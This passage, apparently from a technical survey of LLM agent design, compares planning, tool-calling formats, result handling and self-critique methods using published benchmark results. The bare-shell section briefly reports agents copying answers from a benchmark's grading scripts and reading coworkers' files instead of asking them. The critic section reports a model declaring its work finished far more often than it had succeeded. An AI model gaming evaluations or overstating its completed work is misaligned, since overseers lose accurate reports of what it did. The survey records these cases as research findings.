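The later steps of a fixed plan cannot change in response to earlier results. This matters most in an unknown environment. Xu and colleagues give the example of an ALFWorld task to put a vase in the safe, in a room with a dozen shelves and several drawers and cabinets. The planner isn't given the vase's location, so it has to plan a search of every possible place, whereas a loop can stop searching as soon as it finds the vase.

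A plan also fails if its first assumption is wrong. In some of ReWOO's failures, the plan relied on a Wikipedia search for a person to return the person's age, which a later step would extract. The page did not contain the age, and the plan had no other way to find it.

A fixed plan can still cope better than a loop when the tools fail completely. Xu and colleagues made every tool return a message that it had found no evidence. ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, because it tended to switch back and forth between failing tools until it ran out of room. ReWOO's accuracy fell to 13.2%. The same model scored 37.8% from memory, so the useless results hurt both systems.

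### Plan, execute, replan

The usual remedy is to let the planner revise the plan. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) describes a web agent whose executor turns each step of the plan into a click or a typed entry. After every action, the planner reads the current page and the previous plans and actions, then writes a new plan. If the task is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the first plan cannot name that person, but the next plan can include the name once the executor has opened the contributors page. The plan also works as a memory, carrying important findings forward while the executor discards old page content.

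The system used Llama 3.3 70B in both roles on 165 web tasks, with these success rates:

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

Replanning added ten points with the trained executor. But the planner had also received extra training examples for replanning, so the timing of the plans may not explain the whole gain.

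In *AEROS* (2026), a robot agent completed 70 of 100 simulated trials with a fixed plan and all 100 when it replanned after each step. Replanning took five planner calls per trial instead of one. The researchers had set a 30% chance that an alignment would fail during the task, so the fixed plan failed about that often. The experiment shows that replanning can recover from such failures, but the size of the gain depends on how often the researchers caused them.

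Replanning after every step cancels the token saving. In the ten-step example, a planner that rereads the full history before each step reads 65,000 tokens, the same as the loop, and the solving call adds another 12,000. Replanning once, after step five, adds only 7,000 tokens, for a total of 21,000. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that constant replanning is slow and suggest letting the executor decide when to ask for a new plan.

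The hard part is choosing the moment. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) writes the cost of planning as

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}},$$

where the last term stands for the harm done by erratic replanning, when an agent keeps switching between subgoals or undoing its own work. The benefit of a new plan grows as the old one goes out of date, and especially after a surprising observation. Systems apply this idea in different ways:

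- *PreFlect* replans only when progress stalls or when a condition that the plan relied on no longer holds.
- The factory diagnosis system of Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPulse*, checks after each step whether the remaining steps are still necessary. If a sensor reading turns out to be normal, it drops the search for a cause.
- *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) limits the number of new plans. When its researchers varied the limit from zero to five, the second round fixed most of the failures that replanning could fix at all.

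Replanning does not prevent the common failures of reason-act loops. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), web agents that revised their plans often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as complete too early. Agents with plans solved some tasks that no agent without a plan had solved. But the researchers had selected those tasks because the earlier runs had failed, so some successes could be due to extra attempts.

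### Training a planner

Adding an untrained planner to Erdogan and colleagues' trained executor cut the success rate from 37.0% to 23.6%. The planner lacked information about the websites, and its plans misled the executor.

A planner is easier to train when it works separately from tool use, because the training examples don't need to include tool output. ReWOO trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 GPT-3.5 plans that had led to correct answers. The trained model matched GPT-3.5 as a planner on three question-answering benchmarks.

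*Beyond ReAct* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced ComplexTool-Plan, a planning benchmark built from more than 4,500 tools. The model DeepSeek-V3 first wrote a graph of tool calls, then a user request that would require those calls, and finally a new plan from the request alone, which became the reference answer. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models to imitate such plans, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. A plan with invalid syntax or a circular dependency scored −10, and a plan with disconnected steps scored −2. Any other plan earned up to 5 points for correct dependencies and 5 more for matching the reference exactly.

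On the hard questions, the 8-billion-parameter planner matched the reference plan 31.9% of the time, against 10.6% for Claude 3.7 and 9.8% for GPT-4o. This measure is questionable because DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the reference plans, matched them only 8.2% of the time. That suggests that many questions have several acceptable plans and that the trained planner had partly learned the reference style.

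Results on complete tasks are more informative. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use with simulated services, the planner solved 59.8% of tasks with GPT-4o as executor, while GPT-4 in a ReAct loop solved 48.2%. The two systems used different models to call the tools, so the planner may not account for the whole difference. GPT-4 with a search method that can back up and try another path solved 70.3%. The trained planner needed 2.29 rounds of inference per task, compared with roughly 6 to 18 for the search, but it had only one attempt at the plan.

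Domain knowledge may matter as much as planning skill. *PSE* (2026) replaced Claude Opus with the weaker Claude Haiku in one part of an agent at a time, and the change mattered most in planning. Giving the agent domain tools and descriptions of successful workflows raised the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt from 29% to 55% with Opus and from 5% to 38% with Haiku.

### Decisions stored as graphs

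An agent can often foresee its next action without knowing the result of the current one. After writing a program, a coding agent will compile it, and if that works it will run the tests. In *HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes such actions down in advance as an executable graph. Each action comes with its complete arguments, the actions that must precede it, and a guard, a condition that code can check, such as a successful compilation. If the guard passes, the scaffold runs the stored action without calling the model to repeat a decision it has already made. If the guard fails, the model takes over again, so the system can still respond to surprises.

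On 98 programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, OpenAI's coding agent Codex kept its success rate of 90.8% and used 30% fewer tokens. However, the graphs replaced only 18 model calls across all the tasks, so most of the saving must have come from other changes made at the same time, such as trimming the context. A cleaner test on 257 short Python problems compared the agent with and without execution of the graphs, changing nothing else. With execution on, the agent used 18.6% fewer tokens and solved 93.8% of the problems, against 95.3% with it off. That difference of four problems could easily be chance.

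### A to-do list that the agent keeps

A single agent can also plan without a separate planner by keeping a to-do list. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) gave a coding agent an optional tool that records each task's content, priority and status, and allows only one task to be in progress at a time. The agent rewrites the list as it works and needs no tool to read it, because earlier versions stay in its context.

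Szeider tested the list with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 40 puzzles and scheduling problems, running each three times. On the 20 easy problems, successes rose from 59 to 60 out of 60, while token use almost tripled. On the 20 hard problems, successes fell from 52 to 45 out of 60. The list helped with three problems that the agent had mostly failed, but on three others the agent went from succeeding in all three runs to failing in all three. One of these was a basketball schedule that took an average of 752,000 tokens to solve without the list. With the list, the runs failed after an average of 181,000 tokens. Szeider suggests that maintaining the list distracted the agent.

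These problems were fairly short, and the agent could see the whole history throughout. A list should be more useful when a task is long enough for the agent to lose track of its progress. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) compared a temporary plan with a persistent one in a simulated robot, and also required each tool call to refer to the persistent plan. Success improved most for open-source models on the longer tasks, but each task had only 20 trials, so moderate differences could be noise.

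## The tool-caller and the reasoner: using tools and reading what comes back

The tool-caller turns a step in the plan, such as "find company A's filing date", into a request that software can run, and the reasoner works with the text that comes back. How well they do this depends a good deal on how the scaffold presents the tools and their results.

### A tool call from end to end

The scaffold first puts a definition of each tool into the prompt. For the filing-date question, one definition might read:

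```
name:         search_filings
description:  Search the regulator's database of company filings.
              Returns up to 10 filings with their type and date.
arguments:    company    text, required
              year       whole number, required
              form_type  "annual" or "quarterly", optional
```

Engineers call the list of arguments and their types the schema. The model has no access to the code behind the tool, so it has to choose from the descriptions alone. It then writes a call, usually in JSON, a standard text format for structured data:

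```
{"name": "search_filings",
 "arguments": {"company": "Company A", "year": 2025}}
```

The scaffold parses this text, checks it against the schema, runs the search and adds the result to the history after the call. The model reads the call and the result at the next step.

A call can fail before any tool runs. In the coding agent described in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), a malformed reply triggers an error message and a request to try again. Once the model replies correctly, the scaffold deletes all past error messages except the first. The scaffold in *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), built for small models on a home computer, repairs arguments of the wrong type itself, such as a year written as text where the schema requires a number. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that some weaker models, when given only a command line, also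 call tools that they learned in training but that the scaffold does not have.

If the tool runs and fails, its error text goes into the history like any other observation. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, which can also be confusing, so SWE-agent adds a sentence saying that the command ran successfully and produced no output.

Even the way the scaffold parses a tool call can affect scores. SWE-bench ranks models using a small standard agent, mini-SWE-agent. Its first version searched the model's text for a command, while the second uses native tool calling. The maintainers warn that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

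### Three ways to write an action

The JSON call above is a structured function call, so the model only has to choose a tool and fill in the fields. But every result goes into the history in full, and the model has to copy anything it needs from there into the next call.

In a code-as-action system, the model writes a short program instead, and the scaffold runs it and returns what it prints. The best-known version is CodeAct, published in 2024, which uses Python. For the filing dates, the program could be:

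```
for c in ["Company A", "Company B"]:
    r = search_filings(company=c, year=2025, form_type="annual")
    print(c, r[0].date)
```

This puts two lines into the history instead of two lists of filings, but the model has to write a correct program before it has read any results. Here it assumes the first filing in each list is the right one.

With a bare shell, the model's only tool is the operating system's command line, usually a program called bash. No schema describes the available commands, so the model needs to know the standard ones for searching and editing files and how to chain them together. The scaffold also needs a way to contain the agent, which can run any command.

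In *DeepAgent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a ReAct loop and CodeAct with the same two 32-billion-parameter models on nine benchmarks, giving the agents the relevant tools in advance. CodeAct had the higher success rate in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, but CodeAct's largest gains were 12 points and its largest loss was about 4.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested the format itself more closely in *The Devil Is in the Interface*. They gave three models 65 real software problems, with ten attempts at each, and changed the tools while keeping what the agent could do nearly the same. Agents that wrote Python solved about as many problems as agents with a bare shell, using 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. They saved steps and tokens by packing several operations into one block of code.

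### Commands designed for a model

In 2024, models were much worse at using a shell. Yang and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble was the interface, since people built the Linux command line for people. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of new commands on top of the shell:

- Search commands return a summary of at most 50 matches. If there are more, the agent gets none of them, only a suggestion to search more specifically.
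- A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines and shows the result. If the edit introduces a serious syntax error, the scaffold discards it and shows the agent the error.

They then changed one feature at a time and measured the share of 300 SWE-bench tasks that the agent solved:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
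|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Shell only, with a worked example | 11.0% |

A difference of three points is nine tasks, so the smaller differences could be chance. The larger ones are less likely to be. The agent did worse with a search tool modelled on those in ordinary text editors than with no search tool, because it kept going to the next match until it had looked at every one, which could use up its budget.

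The syntax check addressed a common failure. Just over half of the runs on the full benchmark included at least one rejected edit. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failed edit. Errors are easier to fix when the agent learns about them immediately than when it discovers them several edits later.

In the paper's summary, SWE-agent's gain over the plain shell is 10.7 points, but the shell agent in that comparison had no worked example. When both agents have one, the gain is seven points.

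### The bare shell since 2024

Later models depended less on specialised commands like SWE-agent's. In July 2025 SWE-bench announced that mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python with a shell as its only tool, had solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with the same kind of agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated. The simpler agent cost more to run, however. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the tasks with only a shell, at $1.92 per task, and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, at $0.67.

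In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds outside programming. They used TheAgentCompany, which has 174 tasks in a simulated software firm with chat, file sharing and simulated coworkers, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The table gives the average score on each benchmark, with tokens per task in brackets.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
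|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured calls only | 44.9% (945k) | 45.3% (465k) | 41.1% (397k) | 39.8% (328k) |
| Python restricted to the same tools | 52.9% (406k) | 45.1% (242k) | 40.1% (337k) | 37.8% (256k) |
| Shell only | 69.4% (264k) | 67.1% (377k) | 48.5% (215k) | 44.6% (176k) |
| Shell and structured calls | 67.2% (569k) | 66.3% (508k) | 47.2% (396k) | 45.5% (257k) |

The shell outperformed structured calls in every test, and adding structured calls to the shell raised costs without a clear gain in quality. The gap was widest on TheAgentCompany, which has no tools for language models, so the researchers wrote 60. Those tools did not cover everything an agent could do with a shell. Xu and colleagues left the shell available in most of their designs and found little difference in success. The two experiments suggest that the shell's advantage comes mostly from allowing more actions, and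 that the format of a call affects cost more than success.

Restricted Python used fewer tokens than structured calls. But on TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of its calls succeeded, compared with about 92% for the shell and 93% for structured calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to handle inside a program than one call at a time.

Small structured tools still help weaker models. Xu and colleagues added simple search, view and edit commands to the shell, and measured how often an agent solved a problem in all nine attempts. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, the rate rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, largely because the model wrote fewer malformed commands and broken edits. With Python as its only tool, the rate fell to 0.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 25.2% to 28.3% with the simple commands, but used more tokens because it took several steps to do what it would otherwise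 have done in one line of shell.

A bare shell is also harder to control. During development, Mak and colleagues' shell agents copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking them, until the researchers blocked both. Commercial coding agents have more tools partly for this reason. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, finds that their developers put a lot of work into safety, error recovery and cost control, which benchmark scores do not reflect.

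### When the results are too long

Tool results usually make up much of an agent's history, and the scaffold sends them again at every step. If a result of $r$ tokens arrives after call $j$ in a run of $n$ calls, the model reads it in each of the remaining calls, or

$$r\,(n-j)$$

tokens in all. A web page of 10,000 tokens that arrives after the second of twenty calls costs 180,000 tokens of reading. A 500-token extract of the same page costs 9,000.

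Long tool results can also make the reasoning worse. Showing GPT-4 Turbo whole files instead of 100 lines cut SWE-agent's success rate from 18.0% to 12.7%, though the model's context window could hold 128,000 tokens. Some of that drop may have come from the $4 budget for each run, which long files use up faster. But irrelevant text can distract a model even when it fits in the context window.

The simplest remedy is elision, or cutting old results out of the history. SWE-agent keeps the last five observations in full and reduces each earlier one to a single line. The thoughts and commands remain, so the agent still has a record of what it did. Keeping the full history instead lowered its success rate from 18.0% to 15.0%. But elision conflicts with prompt caching, as does OpenClaw's removal of old images.

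A scaffold can also save the full result to a file and leave only the file's name and a few lines in the history. The agent can then search the file if it needs more. Source code is already on disk, so removing it from a coding agent's history is fairly safe. A web page may have changed by the time the agent returns to it, unless the scaffold saved a copy.

Summarising keeps some of the content in the history. In DeepAgent, a second model condenses long tool results before the main model reads them. The main model can also trigger folding, for instance after finishing a subtask or reaching a dead end. The second model then replaces the whole history with three fixed-format records: a log of the main events, the current subgoal and obstacles, and notes on which tools worked. Without folding, the trained agent's score on GAIA fell from 53.3% to 44.7%. Its score on ToolBench, a collection of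 more than 16,000 callable functions, fell by only one point.

Tool definitions take up space too. An agent with thousands of tools cannot load every description, so Li and colleagues let it search for them. An embedding model $E$ turns each tool's documentation $d_i$ into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent writes a query $q$, the scaffold returns the $k$ tools with the highest values of

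$$\text{sim}\bigl(E(q), E(d_i)\bigr),$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Searching during the task worked better than choosing the tools once from the user's question, with average success of 52.6% against 42.0% across four benchmarks. A likely reason is that the agent often learns which tool it needs only after the first few results. Li and colleagues write that the gains were most pronounced with large sets of tools, but their own figures do not support this. The largest gain, 21 points, came on a benchmark with 54 tools.

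### A separate tool-caller

All of these remedies leave one agent to both find information and reason about it. The alternative is to have a separate agent, the tool-caller, search in its own context window, read the raw results and return only a short answer. The reasoner's history then grows by a few sentences per question, however many pages the tool-caller reads, and the scaffold can run the tool-caller on a cheaper model.

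*Agent-as-Tool* (Zhang, 2025) uses this design for questions that need several facts. One agent, the "Planner", also does the reasoner's work. It writes out its reasoning, sends a sub-question in plain English, reads the reply, and repeats this for at most ten rounds until it can answer. The "Toolcaller" takes each sub-question, searches the web as often as it needs to, and returns a structured summary. The Planner was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the Toolcaller was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

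Only the Planner received training, by the same reinforcement learning method as DeepSeek-R1. Zhang took 180 questions and had the Planner attempt each one 12 times, for 2,160 attempts. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{F1 score of the answer} & \text{if the format is valid} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the F1 score measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference. Zhang masked the Toolcaller's replies during training, so that the Planner got neither credit nor blame for text that it had not written.

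The comparison systems included GPT-4o-mini searching on its own and Search-R1, a single model trained by reinforcement learning to reason over raw search results. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly, followed by the percentage that contain it. The averages for the two single-agent systems are calculated from Zhang's scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini with search | Search-R1 | Two roles, untrained | Two roles, trained |
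|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 51.2 / 62.4 | 58.4 / 72.0 | 60.0 / 71.2 | 63.2 / 75.2 |
| HotpotQA | 32.4 / 59.4 | 47.2 / 64.2 | 35.0 / 55.2 | 37.2 / 57.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.0 / 69.4 | 52.4 / 68.0 | 42.8 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 70.0 |
| MuSiQue | 16.0 / 29.4 | 20.8 / 28.6 | 15.6 / 28.8 | 18.4 / 29.8 |
| Average | 33.7 / 55.2 | 44.7 / 58.2 | 38.4 / 55.8 | 40.9 / 58.1 |

Zhang emphasises Bamboogle, where the trained system beat Search-R1 by 4.8 points on exact matches. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the lead was six answers. Search-R1 had more exact matches on the other three benchmarks, and the two systems tied on average on the looser measure.

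It is also unclear how much the division of labour helped. The two-role system did far better than the 7-billion-parameter model with a single web search, whose answers contained the reference answer 38.4% of the time on average. But GPT-4o-mini reached 55.2% without a Planner, and adding the untrained Planner raised this by less than a point. Most of the improvement over the small model may have come from using a stronger model to search. Zhang did not test the same model in both roles.

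Xu and colleagues did, though for code. One of their designs gave the agent a search subagent that ran on the same model, took a request in plain English, searched the files with ordinary shell commands and returned only snippets. With this design, all three models found more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones, and the share of problems they solved stayed about the same.

### What a digest leaves out

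Suppose the reasoner requests the date company B filed its annual report, and the database lists both the original report and a corrected version. The tool-caller receives only that sub-question, so it may lack the context that the task is to compare first filings, and may return the later date without mentioning the other. The reasoner then has a clearly stated but wrong date. If it had read the raw list, it could have noticed the second entry, perhaps several steps later when the dates looked odd. The short Python program above carries the same risk because it prints only the first date.

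A digest of tool results cannot hold more information about the answer than the results themselves, a point that Tran and Kiela develop formally, but it can make that information easier to use. Whether the digest is better than the raw results depends on how much of the raw text is noise and how well the tool-caller can identify it.

Exact wording is probably lost too. Zhang's system tied with Search-R1 on how often its answers contained the reference answer but scored almost four points lower on exact matches, as one would expect if the reasoner were working from paraphrases. This evidence is weak, because Search-R1's developers used exact match as its training reward, which alone could explain the gap.

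Designers can limit the damage by having the tool-caller return short quotations with their sources and list any conflicting results, and by saving the full text where the reasoner can open it. Zhang's Planner can also send another request. Saving the full text and allowing repeat requests help only if something in the digest prompts the reasoner to check it.

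## The critic: checking work and sending it back

A critic is a model call, or a piece of ordinary code, that checks work before the system relies on it. It receives the task and a draft, which can be a plan, a single step, a program or a finished answer. Some designs also give it a list of criteria, the tool results behind the draft, or the output of a test. Depending on the design, it can do several things with the draft:

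- score it, so that the scaffold can compare it with other drafts or with a pass mark
- write comments for whoever revises it
- reject it, which sends the work back
- choose the best of several drafts.

Some critics check the draft by running unit tests, a compiler or a new search. In the filing-date example, a critic that searches the database again can find the original report that the tool-caller left out. Other critics only reread the draft and give an opinion. They can catch reasoning errors, but if the draft needs a fact that was never retrieved, they don't have it either.

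### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write the draft, the critique and the revision, with a different prompt for each job. For a task $x$, the model $M$ writes a first draft $y_0$. In each round $t$ it then writes feedback $f_t$ and a new draft:

$$f_t = M(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t).$$

The revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model does not repeat old mistakes. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough. In one example, the draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which the next draft used.

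GPT-4 improved on most of the seven tasks:

| Task | One reply | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School-level maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

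The first four scores depend on the judgement of people or GPT-4. On maths, where an answer is either right or wrong, the gain was almost zero. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when the model received an outside signal showing whether its answer was wrong.

Some of the other gains came from differences between the prompts. In the concepts task, the first prompt did not clearly require the text to include every concept, but the feedback prompt had the model identify missing ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, added that requirement to the first prompt. GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single reply, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Running Self-Refine on these drafts lowered coverage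 to 75.1%.

### Correction without outside information

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models can fix their own reasoning. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds. These are some of the accuracy figures, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
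| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

The GPT-4 and Llama figures come from 200 questions each, so GPT-4's first drop is only eight questions. But on both benchmarks, all four models tested gave final answers that were less accurate than their first ones. The large drop on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, probably happened because its wrong options often look relevant, and a request to find problems can push the model towards one of them.

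Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of loop because their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Accuracy could not fall, because the loop revised only wrong answers. Real users can't apply this rule because they don't have the correct answers.

### When a critic helps

Let $p$ be the chance that a draft is right, $a$ the chance that the critic's loop turns a wrong draft into a right one, and $b$ the chance that it turns a right draft into a wrong one. The loop gains $(1-p)a$ from repairs and loses $pb$ from damage, so accuracy changes by

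$$\Delta = (1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is positive only if

$$p < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.06$, the threshold accuracy is about 0.77. A model that is right 60% of the time gains $0.4 \times 0.20 - 0.6 \times 0.06$, or 4.4 percentage points. With the same critic, a model that is right 90% of the time loses 3.4 points, because it has few errors to repair and many right answers to damage.

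Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the answers that 29 open-weight models repaired and damaged when they revised them without outside information. The rates and thresholds below follow from those counts. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

| Model and benchmark | First answer right | $a$ | $b$ | Threshold | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
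| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 points |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected more than a quarter of its wrong answers and spoiled only one in forty of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell slightly because it made 27 repairs and 31 harmful changes. Llama 3.1 8B normally does much better on GSM8K when it writes out its working, so the first prompt may explain both its low starting score and part of its gain.

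The formula can't predict a critic's effect until a developer has estimated $a$ and $b$ on a sample of similar tasks. These rates also change with the model. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Its explanation, as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), is that stronger models' remaining errors are deeper. A better model therefore tends to have a higher $p$ and a lower $a$, and both make a critic less useful.

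Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the same threshold holds for agents that read each other's answers, assuming $a$ and $b$ stay constant from round to round. Each round then closes a fixed fraction, $a + b$, of the gap between the current accuracy and the threshold. With a bad critic, extra rounds therefore lower accuracy further. The 90% model above would fall to 86.6% after one round and 84.1% after two, approaching 77%.

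An outside check changes the result by blocking harmful edits. Suppose the scaffold runs a test after each revision and keeps the old draft if the test fails. If the test passes every good edit but only one harmful edit in ten, $b$ drops from 0.06 to 0.006 and the threshold rises to 0.97. The 90% model then gains 1.5 points.

### Reflexion: a lesson for the next attempt

Asking a model whether its work is finished does not replace such a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports runs in which one coding model submitted its work in every trial but had solved the task in only 44% of them.

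*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) combines checks with a written lesson. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, another model call reads the whole attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor then starts over with the reflection in its prompt. The scaffold keeps at most three reflections, so the prompt stays short. In one ALFWorld game, the agent failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The model wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and the agent won on the second attempt.

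For programming tasks, the evaluator was a set of up to six tests that the model wrote and the scaffold ran. With GPT-4, Reflexion raised accuracy on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%. Shinn and colleagues then removed one part at a time on 50 of the hardest problems, translated into the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
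| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but the pattern fits the threshold. Without tests, the model could not tell when its program was already right, and it kept making harmful edits. Tests alone did not help either, because the model found the errors but its fixes did not address them.

A critic that checks work by running tests depends on the quality of those tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% of a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues blame tests that passed wrong programs. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, against 1% on HumanEval. But passing a wrong program leaves accuracy unchanged, and accuracy falls only if correct programs become wrong. Their finding that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own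 tests were correct fits the drop better, because it means the loop often tried to repair working code.

The other Reflexion results need more caution. On ALFWorld the agent won 130 of 134 games, but it had up to 12 attempts at each. A plain ReAct agent that also retried stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 points behind Reflexion, so the lessons did help. On HotpotQA the scaffold compared each answer with the answer key and let the agent retry only after a failure, the same flaw Huang and colleagues found elsewhere. On WebShop, Reflexion showed no improvement after four attempts, and its reflections were not useful.

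*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found similar limits in code repair when it fed raw error messages back to seven models. The hardest failures to repair were assertion errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong result. Such a message shows that the output is wrong but offers little help with the reasoning. Repairing a program worked better than writing a new one for some models but not others.

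### Tree search with a value judge

Reflexion follows one attempt at a time. Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, which Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, introduced, keeps many partial attempts and uses a critic to choose which one to continue. The attempts form a tree, and each node $s$ is a trajectory so far. The scaffold repeats these steps:

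1. Starting from the root, it moves to the child with the highest value of

$$V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_s}},$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the node, $N_s$ and $N_{\text{parent}}$ count the visits to it and its parent, and $w$ is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

2. It samples several next actions, usually five, and runs them.
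3. The model scores each new node after reading the result of the action. The scaffold averages this score with a self-consistency score, which is higher for actions that the model sampled more than once.
4. It continues from the most promising node until the attempt ends, then updates the values along the path. After a failure, the model also writes a reflection for later attempts.

With GPT-3.5, ReAct answered 32% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly. Taking the best of 50 ReAct attempts raised this to 38%, while Reflexion reached 51% and LATS 63%. LATS fell to 37% without the model's own score and to 58% without reflections, so the score contributed far more than the reflections. These experiments again used the answer key to show every system whether a submitted answer was right, so the figures measure how often a search finds the right answer within 50 attempts when there is a way to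 recognise it.

The programming results are more realistic, because the model wrote its own tests. GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of HumanEval with LATS and 68.1% with Reflexion. For GPT-4 the scores were 92.7% and 91.0%, a difference of about three problems. LATS could write up to 40 programs per problem. On HotpotQA, a successful search used about 173,000 tokens, roughly 18 times as many as a ReAct run in the ReWOO experiments. Tree search also requires actions that the agent can undo. A scaffold can return to an earlier web page or restore an older version of a program, but it cannot take back a sent email.

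### Have reasoning models changed this?

Reasoning models learn to check their work while they think, so their first answer already includes some correction. Part of this ability existed before reasoning models. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that even models without training in long reasoning often recovered within the same reply.

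Models sometimes recover from an error without writing down the correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while a planted error remained in their written working. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. A critic that reads such working can find a real mistake and send the work back even though the final answer is right.

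A second pass is more likely to help when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without tools. One benchmark was SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

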